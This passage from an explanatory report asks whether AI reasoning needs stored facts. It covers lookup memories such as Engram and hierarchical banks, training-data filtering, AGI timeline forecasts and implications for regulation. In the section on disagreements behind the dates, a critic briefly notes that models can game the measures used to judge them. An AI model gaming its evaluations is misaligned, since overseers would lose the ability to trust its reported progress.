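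Differences in training length might explain the disagreement. Qwen used 300 training tokens per active parameter, while DeepSeek's comparison used about 69. With more training, ordinary layers may learn to recognise common phrases efficiently enough that a table helps them little. Neither lab tested this, and the models also differed in other ways. The gain in reasoning at a fixed size is therefore uncertain, but neither lab found that a moderately sized table made reasoning worse.

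Both labs have released models that use the idea. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, Engram makes up about 27% of the parameters that are idle while the model writes a token, close to the share that worked best in the smaller experiments. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 51 billion parameters in its tables and 125 billion in its main network.

A lookup memory can lower a model's accuracy if it is used badly. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added lookup memories to two Qwen models and tested them on biology and chemistry. Qwen3-8B got better at putting the steps of a laboratory protocol in order, with exact answers rising from 39% to 43%. But on questions about protocols, LoRA fine-tuning alone reached 60% accuracy, and combining it with the memory reduced that to 39%. A router that decided for each question whether and how strongly to use the memory brought accuracy back to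 61%. So besides access to facts, a model needs a way to determine when to use them.

### A small core and a large bank

Apple's *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) separates common knowledge from rare knowledge during training. A small core runs on every text, together with four blocks of parameters that the model fetches from a much larger bank, one from each of the bank's four levels. The first level contains 16 blocks, and each further level contains 16 times as many as the one before, for increasingly specific content.

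If all the blocks were the same size, the bank would contain 69,904 of them, and the model would use four at a time. A developer can therefore make the bank very large without making the model much slower. Performance improved with the size of the bank in every configuration tested.

This design also reduces the forgetting of rare facts. A block at the fourth level is active 65,536 times less often than the core, and the texts that update it resemble one another, so common material rarely overwrites the obscure facts it stores. The core might benefit too, because it could use less of its own capacity for those facts, though that is a separate claim from better recall.

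### Leaving knowledge out of the training text

All the designs so far give the model access to the facts. A developer can instead filter a subject out of the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses this filtering as a safeguard for openly released models, to make it hard to restore the missing knowledge by tampering with the weights. Filtering differs from erasing facts after training because the model never learns them.

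Filtering one subject out of the training data can test whether it supports others. If removing virology made a model worse at chemistry, that would be evidence that chemistry draws on virology. But filtering can't settle whether reasoning needs a large store of facts, because the model still learns about history, sport, cooking and every other subject.

### What a lookup may not replace

The database models have the most trouble requesting the right fact. Feldman and colleagues found that forcing their model to do a lookup before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so it had often skipped lookups it needed. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, fewer from not retrieving anything, and very few from misusing a correct fact.

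Such errors would add up over a long problem, as mistakes in single steps do. A model would do better if it could recognize bad results and search again, but recognizing them takes skill.

Links between distant fields are harder to find by lookup. Suppose the mathematics of knots could help answer a biologist's question about how DNA tangles. Someone who knows both subjects might see the connection without looking for it, but a model that knows neither has no obvious reason to search for knots. Feldman and colleagues' training method may even work against such discoveries, because it rewards finding the entry that answers a specific question and pushes everything else away. The closest measurement is HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining facts. The largest memory raised the score of Berges and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model from 13.9 to 20.5, so facts in a lookup store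 can be combined. However, the things to connect are already given in the question, while a researcher often has to discover that a connection exists.

Judging whether a source is plausible also takes some knowledge. Engram's gate does this crudely by suppressing entries that don't fit the context, but it can't detect a well-written false statement. Zhao and colleagues warn that errors in their database can end up in the model's answers, although people can trace and correct them more easily than errors in weights. A model with few facts of its own could compare several sources, which would catch an isolated mistake but not one that all the sources had copied. Background knowledge provides an independent check. For example, a model that knows roughly how large a city can be could question a page that gives a city's population as 900 million.

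Speed depends heavily on the design. Engram's addresses depend only on the text, so the computer can start fetching entries before the network uses them. When Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary memory, outside the graphics processor, it slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%. In *Co-LMLM*, each lookup takes one extra generation step and adds the retrieved text to the context. Zhao and colleagues' version also has to write out the query. Retrieving whole articles gives the model far more to read, most of which may be irrelevant.

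### Have the facts gone, or only moved?

Nearly all these systems move facts out of the model into an external store, and only filtering discards them. In *Co-LMLM*, for example, the model's 360 million parameters take up about 0.7 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while its Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries. In one set of tests, the index stored each entry's vector as a code of 240 numbers. At the usual one byte per number, these codes take up about 58 gigabytes, or 80 times the size of the model, before counting the text of the facts.

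A fact moved to a table or a bank still takes up storage, but it uses almost no computation until the model needs it. A developer can therefore build a fast reasoner without giving up the facts that the model can look up reliably.

This weakens the case for a trade-off in both directions. The Engram results suggest that a model may reason better when a table handles some of its routine recognition, but this supports storing knowledge more efficiently, and the table's facts remain part of the system. The database models show that a model can work without storing many names and dates in its weights, but they still keep the general knowledge needed to understand a sentence and decide what to look up. A cognitive core would need at least that much knowledge, and probably more if it had to find unexpected connections or recognize that a text might be wrong.

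## What do forecasters expect, and what do they assume about reasoning and knowledge?

Forecasts of human-level AI made in 2026 range from 2027 to around 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different events and partly because they disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. They rarely discuss whether a model has to store facts to reason. The answer would affect how much such a system costs and who could run it more than when it arrives.

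### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. They could choose which topics to answer. Slightly more than 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on embodied AI, and 36% those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The 76% is therefore probably a share of far fewer than 475 people.

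Other answers suggest why so many had doubts. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques would have to be symbolic to reach human-level reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the experts who wrote the report saw other gaps, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular past events. Most respondents (77.5%) thought that a process must be able to incorporate knowledge to count as reasoning. But a model can do this by reading a document, so their answer doesn't imply that the facts must be in the weights.

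AAAI published these results in March 2025, two months before o3 scored 3% on a puzzle test that models have now almost solved. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the respondents were right. The question's wording will also leave room for argument, because much of the progress since then came from better methods as well as from scaling. Someone who thought new methods were necessary could point to the changes labs have made. A supporter of scaling could reply that o1 already combined reinforcement learning with long chains of thought in 2024, so that combination was a "current approach" when AAAI asked. No survey since then seems to have repeated the question, so it is hard to tell how far opinion has moved.

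### How Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

*Will scaling work?* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2023) presents a debate between an imaginary believer in scaling and a sceptic. The sceptic estimates that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ operations, and so about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. The believer answers that models can produce their own data. Once a model solves a problem even once in 100 attempts, reinforcement learning can reward that success and raise the success rate.

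The sceptic and the believer also argue about knowledge. The sceptic objects that some questions on the MMLU exam, such as who was US president when Bill Clinton was born, test memory, and adds that Plato was not an idiot just because he didn't know modern physics. The believer thinks the most efficient way to compress a physics textbook is to understand the physics, so a model that learns to predict the text also learns to reason about it.

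Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right. By July 2025 he had lowered the 70% to 60%, according to the show notes of the Limitless Podcast. He had also begun to argue that models lack basic learning abilities that people use in their jobs. Models were improving quickly at the time, but mostly on tasks that did not require them to learn a job over months.

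The sceptic's estimate of training compute now looks too high. According to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a billionth of the sceptic's figure. Yet Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

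Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites that statistic as one reason he changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel was persuaded most by progress in mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. He concedes Toby Ord's point that models prove theorems but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. He thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want new concepts for their own sake, while a lab mainly wants a recipe that trains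 better models, and it can test each candidate by running it. As an example, he cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many had already seen what attention was good for.

Patel's argument depends on models that contain a lot of knowledge. He attributes their discoveries to persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. A model without those ideas would have to search for them, with no indication of which field to look in. This is in some tension with his 2025 suggestion that a cognitive core might shrink to tens of millions of parameters, unless such a small model were very good at looking things up.

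### Which event does each forecast date?

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when two kinds of AI will arrive. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists once a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

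Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He discusses the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

The most recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

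| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
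| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Panel of superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Panel of experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The first two forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The panel's medians are instead conditional on the panel agreeing by 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that condition, the median expert gave a 50% chance of agreement by 2050 and 25% by 2039. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, although medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

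A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 doesn't contradict the panel's forecast of AGI in 2050, because the AI researcher would need to excel in only one occupation and could be very expensive. But Lifland and colleagues don't expect such a long gap, and neither does Patel.

### How the short forecasts reach 2027

Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extend several recent trends to the point where AI could replace a lab's researchers:

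- The trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- The rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates gives late 2027.
- Self-reports of how much more work people get done with AI give mid-2028.

None of these three calculations includes further acceleration as AI improves. The group's full model includes it, and gives a median of February 2027 across the runs that match the 1.7 figure.

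The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several rely on METR's findings at one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasts also changed suddenly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly, and even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. A surprise that large is a good reason to change the forecast, but also to distrust the model that produced the old one, and the group has not yet worked out why its forecast was wrong.

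Erdil mainly doubts that software improvements alone can set off an explosion. Suppose a lab's chips and data are fixed, and its AI researchers double how efficiently it uses them in one year. If better AI then makes the next doubling take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, progress runs away within two years. But if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, the doublings may keep taking a year or slow down. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in the runaway case, while Kokotajlo gives that case a probability above 50%.

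Erdil still expects AI to improve. He predicts that by the end of 2027, models will be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If those abilities don't appear by then, even his forecast would look too optimistic.

### Who has been right so far?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders expected something in six months, it would have worked well to assume six to 18 months.

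The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel shows the same bias. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened within a year. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year models would complete 80% of software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a task length of 3.1 hours at that success rate before the survey closed.

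This record is a reason to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, but not all the way to 2027. The missed forecasts were about mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. The panel's definition of AGI covers every office job, including many where a computer can't check the answer, and also sets a limit on cost.

### The disagreements behind the dates

Patel agrees that skill in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to other work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects the gains to spread through AI research instead. Models that excel at this research would find better learning methods, which would then help with video editing and everything else. This has precedents. Researchers built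 the transformer for translation and the first reasoning models for school mathematics and simple code, and both proved useful far more widely.

This only works if a lab can measure general progress. Cindy Wu, a critic whose comment Patel discusses, argues that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel proposes testing how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also relies on pretraining loss, which is easy to check but misses a lot: o3 reasoned far better than GPT-4o even though their losses were almost the same. Models also do poorly at choosing between research proposals, which supports Wu's argument because a lab can't test every idea at full scale.

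Even if AGI needs a new architecture, as critics argue, that may affect its arrival date less than it first appears. If today's designs scale far enough to produce an excellent AI researcher, that researcher might invent whatever the designs lack. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as poor data efficiency to disappear this way. An early forecast is therefore not evidence that the transformer is enough, and AAAI's sceptics and the AI Futures Project could both be right if AGI arrives soon but on a new architecture.

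It is also possible that no new architecture is needed. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, which human researchers can produce without being experts in any subject other than AI. An AI that does research could presumably do the same.

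The forecasts also differ in how much they depend on AI learning on the job. This ability matters more for the panel's AGI, which has to cover jobs that take years to learn in one firm, than for an automated AI researcher whose lab keeps training new models on what the old ones discovered. Patel still objects that models lack this ability, but he has become more confident that automated research will fix the problem.

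### What would a compact reasoner change?

If reasoning needs few parameters, small models should catch up with each advance fairly soon while still knowing less. A gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about 50 billion parameters at four bits each, a twentieth of a trillion-parameter model. The number of parameters needed for a given score on general benchmarks has halved about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model that fits on the card would match the larger model's score after 4.3 halvings, or roughly 15 months.

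Li found no such trend for facts, so the small model would still lag on closed-book questions no matter how long its developers waited. That needn't be a serious handicap if the model can look facts up. A home computer could keep a large table of facts in ordinary memory, as DeepSeek's Engram experiments did with very little loss of speed.

The closest real measurement is for contest problems. VibeThinker-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, outscored o3 on most of the mathematics and programming tests they shared, 14 months after o3's release. That fits the prediction for a compact reasoner. But the model fell further behind on harder programming problems and had ordinary results on logic puzzles, which don't fit the prediction, so the 14-month lag applies to a narrow set of skills.

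Open-weight models have a much shorter lag, but that lag includes models too large for most people to run at home. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Kimi K3, from the same family, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each.

The proofs of autumn 2026 allow a harder test. If the models behind them had about a trillion parameters, and the model size needed for research-level reasoning shrinks at the usual rate, a model that runs on a gaming card should produce comparable proofs by early 2028. If they had 5 trillion, the date would be late 2028. If small models keep matching frontier models on school contests but still fail at research, advanced reasoning would seem to need a large stock of uncommon methods or facts.

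The outcome also matters for regulation. A rule that applied only above a certain number of parameters would miss a small model that reasoned as well as the best models. A rule based on training compute would do somewhat better, because it could cover the large model that taught the small one, but the small model's own training might use too little compute to be covered. Regulators would then have to test what models can do. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training text would also protect less if a good reasoner could find the missing facts elsewhere.

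If strong reasoning cannot fit in a small model, the most capable models will stay in data centres for longer and rules based on model size will remain more effective. The arrival of AGI, as the panel defines it, would then depend partly on running costs. Under that definition, an AI that does the work of someone who costs an employer $400 a day can cost at most $2,000 a day. A model could therefore outperform every professional and still not qualify because it was too expensive to run.
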